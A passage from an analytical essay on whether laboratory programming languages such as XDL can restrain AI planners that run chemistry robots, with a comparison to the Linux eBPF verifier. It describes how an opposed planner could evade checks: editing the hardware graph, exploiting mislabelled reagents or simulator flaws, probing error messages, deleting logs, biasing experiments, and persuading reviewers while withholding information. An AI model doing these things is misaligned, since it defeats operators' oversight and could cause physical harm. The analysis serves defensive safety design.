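No program can attach a module the robot lacks. Modules and reagents also have to be considered together, because new equipment can make more reactive chemicals from a harmless stock. Heating salt water only concentrates it, but passing an electric current through it produces chlorine, hydrogen and sodium hydroxide, as the chemical industry does on a large scale. The three-bottle robot would need new limits if someone added an electrochemical cell.

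Engineers can fit XDL to a machine with fewer abilities by writing versions of only some of its steps, as they did for the Opentrons OT-2, the pipetting robot that ran two of ACRA's programs. Those steps were enough for Pagel and colleagues to make 4-(4-nitrophenyl)morpholine and a derivative of caffeic acid.

The shortened documentation that ACRA received only guides the model. The OT-2's software sets a firmer limit because it has no instructions for carrying out the missing steps. If a step is missing only because nobody has written the code, a planner with access to the robot's Python library might write it, but code can't make up for a part that the robot doesn't have.

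An operator could deliberately do the same on a Chemputer by removing steps from the software for one machine. XDL would not change for other users, and the planner could not restore the steps from inside an XDL file.

### Interlocks and firmware

An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous action. A centrifuge lid stays locked while the rotor spins, and many laboratory hotplates have a separate circuit that cuts the power above a temperature set by hand. A planner cannot change that setting if it can only be changed by turning a screw.

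Interlocks respond only to what they measure. A hotplate with its cut-out set at 300 °C would allow the program that heated methanol to 100 °C. A chemist who knew that the run used methanol could lower the cut-out to 80 °C, which is hot enough to boil the solvent but would stop the program from heating it to 100 °C.

Firmware, the software stored inside a device, often enforces limits too, such as a maximum pump speed. These are less secure than mechanical limits because manufacturers usually provide a way to update firmware or change its settings. XDL has no step for doing this, but a planner that can send raw commands to the device may be able to.

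Restarting after a fault needs the same care. According to Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), agents that use the company's new device standard can recover from some hardware errors without human help. That is useful when a plate jams. But an agent may not distinguish a tripped interlock from any other error, so a person should have to reset the interlock by hand. Anthropic is still working with its partners on safety evaluations, which it plans to develop before making the standard open source.

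### The hardware graph and its labels

The compiler checks programs against the hardware graph, an ordinary JSON file that lists the robot's equipment, so anyone who can edit the file can change the result of those checks. A planner with permission to edit it could raise a heater's listed maximum from 300 °C to 400 °C, and the compiler would then accept a program it had rejected. The real heater would still stop at 300 °C. Similarly, if the planner listed a filter the robot doesn't have, a program that uses the filter would compile but fail at the bench.

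False reagent names are worse because no part of the machine detects the error. If the graph lists a bottle of acid as water, the pump will deliver acid when the procedure calls for water.

Pagel and colleagues used a predefined graph, and their software fitted each new program to it. With this setup, a planner has to work with the equipment it is given. The Chemputer's compiler can instead generate a graph to suit each program, which is convenient for a chemist who wrote the program. An operator trying to restrain a planner is safer keeping the graph fixed, storing it where the planner can't edit it, and letting only named staff change it.

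Even a graph written in good faith can be wrong if someone fills or connects the wrong bottle. A barcode doesn't solve this, since it identifies the container rather than its contents. Sensors can catch some of these mistakes. On the three-bottle robot, a conductivity sensor would distinguish salt solution from water, and a camera would recognise the dye. But sugar solution would pass both tests as water, because it is colourless and hardly conducts electricity.

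Better instruments can identify far more substances, but the error correction that Cronin and colleagues propose starts only once a reaction is under way. It could reveal that a mislabelled bottle had made a reaction go wrong, though only after the robot had mixed in the contents. Preventing the mistake would require testing each bottle before use.

Substances the robot makes have no supplier's label. The software may record an intermediate only as the contents of a particular flask. An inventory of purchased bottles won't include it unless someone analyses it and adds it.

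### Who can approve a run

Many institutions require a person or committee to approve hazardous work before it starts. At SLAC, a US physics laboratory run by Stanford University, protocols for moderately hazardous biological agents go to a biosafety manager and then to a Stanford panel. Work can begin only after the laboratory has met the panel's conditions. But a panel like this reviews a type of work, and one approval may cover many separate runs. The review would restrain an AI planner only if someone also checked that each program stayed within the approved protocol.

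Turner quotes Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, as favouring explicit human authorisation of runs, along with the ability to monitor and pause experiments. AutoDNA already simulates its instrument code, but Turner points out that this finds execution errors, and that deciding whether an experiment is open to misuse takes a separate assessment.

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) allows only members of a customer's finance team to create experiments and put them in the queue, and only an administrator to add someone to a team. It also restricts use of the laboratory to human beings working through Emerald's interfaces, and forbids some kinds of automated access without written permission. But Emerald sells a service for running scripts unattended, so it is unclear how these terms apply to an AI planner that works for a human customer.

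A contract that makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, even without their knowledge, gives them a reason to keep logins away from the planner. It cannot physically stop a planner that has a team member's login.

Approval is weakest where no institution requires it. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may increase the number of hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories working outside standard safety procedures. If one person owns the robot, stocks it and runs the planner, no one else has to approve the work.

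### Review by cloud laboratories and suppliers

Cloud laboratories can review the customer, the materials and the protocol. Brockmann and colleagues report that new customers generally must give personal details, payment information and a commercial or academic affiliation. They question how well a provider can verify an affiliation, and they expect such checks to hinder independent groups more than states, which could act through a real university.

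Emerald requires customers to disclose truthfully what their samples are, and bars them from sending anything that needs more than a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second-lowest of four levels. If a sample contains a potentially hazardous substance that is new to Emerald, the company must certify the substance's database entry before accepting the sample. Anyone using a legally restricted material must provide the paperwork. But customers choose the database entry that describes each sample, so these rules also depend on customers labelling their samples honestly.

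Much less is public about how protocols are reviewed. Emerald Cloud Lab reserves the right to inspect any experiment for safety and to refuse one for any reason, but the inspection clause sets no criteria and does not commit the company to inspecting every experiment. Its *Security Center* lists policies on access control and asset management, but directs customers to a security review for sensitive documents. Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some providers screen the types of experiment customers request, but do not name the providers or describe their methods. An outsider therefore can't tell how likely a cloud laboratory is to stop a harmful protocol written in valid code.

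The task is hard even for a careful provider. A listed pathogen or weapons precursor is an obvious warning sign, but Brockmann and colleagues find few other obvious signs, especially when the work involves a new substance that isn't on any list.

A formal protocol makes some of this review easier to automate. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype that converts Emerald protocols and files similar to Autoprotocol into a common format. It then examines the whole workflow, including where materials come from and the order of operations. According to its web page, *Biosafety Workflow Analyzer*, the tool is meant to send protocols to the right human reviewer rather than approve them. It is a proof of concept and is little evidence of what commercial laboratories use.

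Suppliers can refuse an order before a chemical or a piece of DNA reaches any robot. Many countries control acetic anhydride, which is used to make aspirin, because criminals also use it to make illegal drugs. For DNA orders, *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?*, from the US research organisation Battelle, cites US government guidance from 2010 and an industry protocol. Battelle argues that suppliers have to act on screening results, either by resolving the concern about a flagged customer or by informing the police. NIST, the US standards agency, also runs a programme called *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* and updated its page in August 2026.

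Official rules are harder to apply to cloud laboratories. The US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, a Biden-era policy quoted in *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, defines them as highly automated laboratories that people operate remotely by specifying protocols in software. Export controls cover listed chemicals, organisms and equipment that cross a border. Brockmann and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the code for an experiment would count as controlled technology. If the laboratory supplies the materials and returns only data, customs officers have no goods to inspect. As of May 2025, the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, had not published guidance on how companies should organise their compliance.

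### Logs

Automated laboratories keep unusually complete records, since every action begins as a command. Lab Manager's *This lab allows scientists to conduct experiments remotely at any time* describes Emerald's system as recording every aspect of every experiment. Turner wants such records to include who authorised the work.

People can use a log to prevent later runs, though not the one it describes. Emerald may suspend a customer who breaks its rules, which stops the customer's queued experiments. Experiments already running may continue if Emerald allows it. The company can also ban the customer permanently.

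Brockmann and colleagues think the records could serve as evidence in criminal investigations, but they note that in many countries a breach of export controls is a crime only if the exporter intended it, and a list of commands doesn't show why someone sent them. Intent would be even harder to prove if a planner chose the commands and its user had asked only for a result.

Logs deter misuse through the threat of punishment, which works on people, so they restrain a planner mainly through the customer who is accountable for it. They also have to be stored where the planner can't tamper with them. XDL has no step for deleting a log, but a planner that can run general code on the same computer might delete one, which is a reason to keep the logs on a separate machine.

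Logs use the same labels as the hardware graph, so if a bottle of acid was listed as water, the log will show that the robot added water. Weighing the bottles gives an independent check on quantities. If a bottle weighed 500 grams on Monday and the week's programs used 40 grams, it should weigh 460 grams on Friday. If it weighs less, the cause could be a leak, a faulty pump or a run that nobody recorded.

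## Whether the limits hold against a capable planner

An operator who uses XDL or a similar language to restrain a planner relies on three premises:

1. The planner can act only through programs that the laboratory accepts (the route premise).
2. Accepted programs cause only the permitted effects (the effects premise).
3. No combination of permitted effects gives a result that the operators would reject (the combinations premise).

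If all three are true, the planner cannot bring about an unwanted result, however skilled it is, but it may be able to if any of them is false.

Redefining the permitted effects moves the difficulty from one premise to another but does not remove it. If operators declare that overfilling a flask is not a permitted effect, the combinations premise becomes easier to defend, because no combination of permitted effects includes an overfilled flask. But the effects premise becomes harder to defend, because the checks must then reject every program that would overfill one.

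### Three kinds of planner

An error-prone planner shares its operators' aims but makes many mistakes, as GPT-3 did when it wrote XDL. A cooperative planner shares their aims and plans well. An opposed planner plans equally well but pursues a goal its operators would reject, perhaps because a user requested it or because training unintentionally produced it.

Imperfect checks can protect a laboratory well from an error-prone planner, because the planner isn't looking for gaps in them. If one in 1,000 of its programs would damage something and the checks catch 95% of those, a damaging program reaches the robot about once in 20,000 submissions.

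The same checks give much less protection against a planner that keeps trying. If it submits 50 different damaging programs, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. This figure is only an illustration, because real checks are not random and similar programs tend to fail together. But the detailed error messages that helped GPT-3 correct its XDL would also help a planner that is trying to evade the checks learn what they accept.

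A laboratory can limit resubmissions and have someone read the refusals, which may be few enough to read quickly. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a test in Toronto in which an AI agent ran measurements on a real instrument. Software refused or deferred 12 requests out of 465 tool calls.

| Premise | Error-prone planner | Cooperative planner | Opposed planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Uses another route by accident | Uses another route if that seems the best way to do the job | Looks for another route |
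| Effects | Runs into wrong labels or models by chance | Reports a mismatch if it notices one | May choose a program because of a mismatch |
| Combinations | Usually produces something useless | Avoids the bad results that it foresees | Chooses the combination that serves its end |

### Harmless steps and unwanted results

The premise about combinations is the weakest of the three, because a language of operations describes the robot's actions but not what they produce. Adding, heating, chilling and filtering produced coloured salt water on one robot and aspirin on another. A parser that checks only the steps has no basis for allowing one product and refusing the other.

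If the planner is error-prone, the premise can be false with little harm, because few accidental combinations make anything of interest. A cooperative planner can still produce a bad result that nobody told it to avoid. If a chemist asks it to recover as much salt as possible, it might rinse the filter 50 times and leave litres of dilute waste. Once the chemist sets a limit on waste, the planner will comply.

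A planner working against the laboratory looks for a combination of steps that serves its own goal, which need not involve dangerous chemicals. If it wanted one catalyst to look better than another, it could give the first a longer reaction time in each comparison. Every step would be valid, every temperature in range and no one hurt, but the laboratory would draw the wrong conclusion.

Removing steps from the language works poorly as a limit for general chemistry. ACRA found substitutes for instructions that XDL lacked, and even a much smaller vocabulary allows an enormous number of programs. If Cronin and colleagues are even roughly right that four basic actions are enough to make any stable molecule, a set of operations broad enough for ordinary synthesis will not usefully limit which products can be made.

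An operator can do better by approving whole procedures with a few blanks to fill in. A blueprint that offers three solvents, five temperatures and four reaction times has only 60 versions. A chemist can consider all of them and try the doubtful ones under supervision first. People can then check the combinations premise, provided they also limit how the planner may chain the procedures together. However, this gives the planner little more freedom than fixed function calls would.

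The Toronto laboratory restricted its agent even more. People designed and prepared 28 small reactions, and the agent chose which to measure next with an instrument that separates the compounds in a sample and identifies them by mass. Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the objective, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples it could use. Within those limits it worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results in that time.

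No sequence of those measurements could start a new reaction, so the combinations premise was close to true for chemical hazards. The agent could still have wasted material or ranked the reactions wrongly. The team next wants the agent to choose which reactions to prepare, and the argument would then have to cover chemistry too. The existing checks are "operational rather than chemical", so they do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

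### Rules about results

Instead of restricting steps, an operator can restrict the state of the laboratory. *Safe-SDL* describes the state as a list of values such as temperatures, pressures and positions, and defines a function *h* that is zero or positive whenever the state is safe. For a flask that must stay at or below 60 °C, with *T* as its temperature, the function could be:

h = 60 − T

A controller then limits how fast *h* may fall:

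dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how fast a flask may warm as it approaches 60 °C. With γ at 0.1 per minute, a flask at 50 °C may warm by at most 1 °C per minute, one at 59 °C by at most 0.1 °C per minute, and one at 60 °C not at all. If the planner's command would exceed the allowed rate, the controller replaces it with the closest command that would not.

This limit does not depend on which steps the planner uses or why, so it can hold against a planner that tries to get around it as well as one that makes mistakes. It requires a working thermometer, a reasonable model of how the flask heats up, and enough cooling to handle any heat from the reaction. Like other run-time checks, it also works for plans written in Python.

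Other designs apply similar rules before a run. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulated laboratory that checks container capacities, stirring speeds, the space around moving parts and whether reagents are compatible. It can reject a program whose steps are all valid if they would combine two incompatible reagents.

A rule about the product is much harder to enforce than a rule about temperature, because software would have to predict what the reagents will form or analyse the mixture afterwards. A list of forbidden products also omits new substances. The rules in LabGuard, the monitoring system that Yang and colleagues built, fall into four groups: compatibility of materials, physical handling, equipment and procedure, and the working environment, including protective equipment and waste. None of these groups covers the purpose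 of an experiment, so such rules would not catch the biased catalyst comparison.

A limited stock of reagents is a more reliable restriction on what a planner can make than most software rules, but a laboratory that wants its planner to discover new compounds has to stock more than a few harmless chemicals.

### When the software is wrong about the laboratory

The effects premise fails when an accepted program does something the software did not predict. The cause may be a mislabelled bottle, a faulty sensor or chemistry that nobody understands well. Cronin and colleagues acknowledge that complex syntheses can lead to unexpected reactions or products. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* calls robotic platforms without sensors "dangerous and not universal".

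An error-prone planner runs into these mismatches by chance, and staff can correct each one after it causes a problem. A cooperative planner may help find them, for example by noticing that the liquid in a bottle labelled "water" conducts electricity far too well. An opposed planner has no reason to report a mismatch that helps it reach its goal.

Simulation has the same weakness. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI scientists on simulated versions of real laboratories. The laboratories had run 371 of the 471 parameter values it lists, and the other 100 are extrapolations. The benchmark's developers warn that a strong agent may look for conditions where the extrapolation works in its favour, or for other flaws in the simulation.

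A simulator's record on ordinary programs may therefore overstate its reliability on programs written by an opposed planner. If the simulator predicts 99% of ordinary runs correctly, an opposed planner's programs may come mostly from the other 1%. A cooperative planner can cause the same problem. If it searches thousands of simulated conditions for the highest yield, it may pick the one whose yield the simulator overestimates most.

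Laboratories can reduce the problem by comparing simulations with real runs, leaving wide safety margins and trying unfamiliar procedures on a small scale first. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes software that would block actions or stop safely when measurements deteriorate or safety margins become too small. Systematic safety tests on hardware are not yet complete.

### Other routes and least authority

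Whether the planner can control the equipment only through the laboratory language depends on what else it can use, such as a Python tool that can reach the pumps or, for a planner that writes Symbolic Lab Language, the rest of the Wolfram Language.

Better models may make more use of tools outside the limits. Bai and colleagues gave several models the same restricted graphs for chemistry calculations, along with a tool for running Python. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2, the models' use of the main chemistry software stayed about the same, but they called the Python tool more often. The models were allowed to do this, but an operator who assumed that the graphs covered everything the agent did would have been more wrong with each new model.

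The standard remedy in computer security is the principle of least authority, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. A planner that writes XDL might need permission to read the hardware graph and submit a file. It would not need permission to edit the graph, contact the pumps, approve a run or install software.

Least authority helps with all three kinds of planner because it does not depend on knowing the planner's goals. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), an agent with broad inherited permissions sometimes acted outside its task even though nobody had given it a hostile goal, and simple restrictions substantially reduced these actions.

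In the Toronto system, for example, the agent had Python and web search, but it could only send requests to the instrument, and software checked each one. Nine of the 12 refusals came from checks in the agent's own software on the laboratory's server, and the other three came from a separate service on the instrument's computer. An operator worried about an adversarial planner should put the most important checks on the instrument's side, where a fault in the agent's software cannot switch them off.

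All 12 refusals involved ordinary problems, such as repeated requests, a full queue or another user's session. They show that the checks work during normal use, but they are not evidence of how the checks would perform against a planner that tries to get around them. The researchers did not test the emergency stop during the experiment.

People also bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the experiment, the researcher raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved experiment, so the change went straight into the database. The change was harmless, but it shows why a system needs a convenient way to make legitimate exceptions. Without one, staff will improvise, and their workaround may remain usable afterwards.

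A planner can also act by asking people to do things. When the Toronto software blocked a measurement because the researcher had not yet enabled the agent, the agent posted its request in the project's chat room. This was the right response, and the researcher could still say no. But a planner working against the researchers could use the same channel to argue for a new reagent or a wider temperature range, and choose what information to leave out.

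A reviewer can reduce this risk by judging the program before reading the planner's explanation, or by getting a second opinion from someone who hasn't worked with the planner. The risk is hard to remove entirely, since a planner is useful largely because people act on its suggestions.

### Requests for more steps

Users regularly ask for steps that a language lacks, and developers have good reasons to add them. The 26 additions to XDL that Pagel and colleagues proposed came from real procedures. Refusing them all would make XDL less useful for its original purpose.

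Each addition can weaken the language as a limit, partly because new steps combine with old ones. If all 26 proposals became steps, the total would rise from 44 to 70, the number of possible pairs from 946 to 2,415, and the number of possible groups of three from 13,244 to 54,740. Some proposals are only new settings for existing steps, and most combinations are harmless. But a developer who reviews a new step by itself has not checked what it makes possible when combined with other steps.

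Some additions to a laboratory language, such as control over the rate of heating, make a laboratory safer. How much an addition weakens the limits on a planner depends on which results it makes possible, and one new way to handle reactive chemicals may make more results possible than a long list of safe measurements.

A planner that helps extend the vocabulary can loosen its own limits. ACRA only suggested missing operations for people to consider, while Bai and colleagues had coding agents write their own graphs. Both uses save work, but the vocabulary no longer limits a planner that can define a step, write the code for it and then use it.

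The remedy is to let the planner propose a new step but have someone else approve the definition and install the code before the planner can use it. The approver also needs to know why the step was missing, because a past operator may have left it out on purpose.

Even when the shared language includes a step, an operator can limit that step to the projects that need it, in line with the principle of least authority. This takes continuing effort, though, and leaving every step switched on is easier.

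### eBPF in the Linux kernel

Programmers have faced a similar problem in Linux, where the arguments and mistakes are public. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a fault in it can crash the computer or expose its data. eBPF is a restricted language for adding small programs to a running kernel, for instance to monitor network traffic. Before such a program runs, software called the verifier checks that it uses memory safely and always finishes (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, *Keel*, 2026).

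Like XDL, eBPF has grown. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* records that Linux 4.14, released in 2017, allowed eBPF programs at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. According to *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026), a program can now call a function that repeats a piece of code a million times. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that the instruction set had reached its fourth version by July 2023.

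Much of the growth is in helper functions, which are pieces of kernel code that eBPF programs may call. They play the same role as steps in XDL. In the Linux kernel documentation, *BPF Design Q&A* explains that the design forces developers to add major features this way, and *eBPF verifier* warns that developers have to think through the safety of each function they make available. *eBPF verifier* also describes giving different types of program different sets of functions, which follows the principle of least authority.

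The verifier sometimes rejects safe programs. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes one block of data into an 800-byte space and then uses whatever space is left for a second block. The total can never exceed 800 bytes. But the verifier tracks the second block's start and length separately. Each could be as large as 800, so the verifier rejects the program on the grounds that the data might reach byte 1,600. A simple checker for laboratory programs could likewise reject a safe program in which the robot partly fills a flask and then tops it up.

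*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes developers who had to rewrite safe code because the verifier rejected it. Users of a strict laboratory language would probably have to do similar rewriting, and would press for looser checks.

A program can also pass the verifier and still be wrong. *Heimdall* (2026) identifies nine kinds of bug in accepted programs. It reports 137 places in 115 programs where the code did not check whether a helper function had succeeded.

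Hardware caused a different kind of failure. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in processors that run instructions early based on a guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but can leave traces that reveal secret data. The verifier had considered only the paths that a program could officially take. Developers extended it to defend against Spectre, but the new defences rejected many useful programs. *VeriFence* (Gerhorst, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) describes a less restrictive defence that cut the rejected share from 54% to zero. Spectre is the closest parallel to a failure of the effects premise, because the software's model of the machine was wrong.

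The checking software can be faulty too. Researchers have proposed letting programmers supply a mathematical proof when the verifier cannot tell that a program is safe. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in a checker for such proofs, some of which could have let unsafe programs through. They wrote a replacement and proved that it accepts only valid proofs, but this guarantee still relies on the verifier to state correctly what must be proved.

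Linux relies on more than the verifier to keep out hostile programs. By default, only users with special privileges can load eBPF programs, according to *eBPF Documentation*. The maintainer Alexei Starovoitov (2019) wrote in *Unprivileged BPF access via /dev/bpf* that in practice eBPF had no unprivileged users. In December 2025, the Google engineer Maciej Żenczykowski, in *'fix' for undefined future potential exploits of BPF_PROG_LOAD*, cited years of problems with the verifier and related code. He proposed a switch that would block all new programs from loading.

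The eBPF verifier has made it practical for trusted users to extend the Linux kernel, but the people who know the verifier best also restrict who may submit a program. A laboratory that accepted an adversarial planner's programs because they were written in XDL would be relying on its language more than Linux relies on eBPF.

Limiting a planner is in some ways easier in a laboratory than in software. Syntheses take hours and use up materials, so a planner has fewer chances to experiment, and a chemist may have time to read every program. But it is harder in a more important way, because "a result that the operators would reject" lacks the kind of precise definition that lets software test for safe use of memory.

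### Restraint or error reduction

The best argument for laboratory languages is that some of their guarantees hold regardless of the planner's skill or goals. If an expanded XDL file contains no step that adds acid, running it will not add acid from a correctly labelled bottle, however capable the planner is. XDL also excludes actions unrelated to chemistry, such as deleting a log.

An opposed planner also has to write its whole procedure in a form that people and software can examine before it runs, and the file remains as evidence afterwards. Cronin and colleagues hope that chemists will eventually be able to specify and verify chemical programs formally. In a laboratory with a narrow purpose, few reagents and no other tools for the planner, these advantages together could be a real restraint.

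The best argument against this view is that other precautions provide most of the restraint. Unavailable reagents, separate approval and limited permissions would also restrict a planner that wrote Python. The language mainly prevents invented steps, missing settings and impossible temperatures, mistakes a skilled planner rarely makes. Its readability may not help much either if an unwanted experiment looks like ordinary chemistry.

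Staff who see hundreds of valid programs run without trouble may also start approving new ones with less care. Those runs would show that the planner is competent without testing what the language could stop if the planner had a different aim.

The case that the language mainly reduces error, rather than limiting the planner, is stronger for a general synthesis laboratory with well-stocked shelves. A capable planner could combine permitted steps into a harmful synthesis there, using the language as its designers intended and without needing a fault in the parser or the robot.

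### No test against an opposed planner

Nobody appears to have published a test of XDL, Symbolic Lab Language or Autoprotocol against a planner seeking an unwanted result. Pagel and colleagues tested a system that was trying to reproduce published chemistry. Their success rates measure how well a cooperative planner can write XDL, but provide very little evidence about whether XDL could restrain a planner seeking an unwanted result.

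Related studies address different questions. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests how well AI agents reason about hazards and plan safely in a laboratory. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is closer, because it tests whether attackers can steer chemistry agents towards releasing hazardous written procedures, but its simulated workflow involves no laboratory language or robot.

Researchers could test the limits directly without dangerous chemistry by stocking a robot with food dyes, forbidding green solutions, and telling a planner to make one anyway. They could give the same planner fixed function calls, XDL and Python in turn, and count how often it made a green solution with each. Repeating the test without the colour sensor, the human reviewer or a particular rule would show how much each one contributed. The test would also need to include legitimate tasks, because a system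 that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

Although a limit would clearly have failed if the planner got around it, the planner's failure to do so would not prove that the limit holds, because a more capable planner might find a program that the first one missed.
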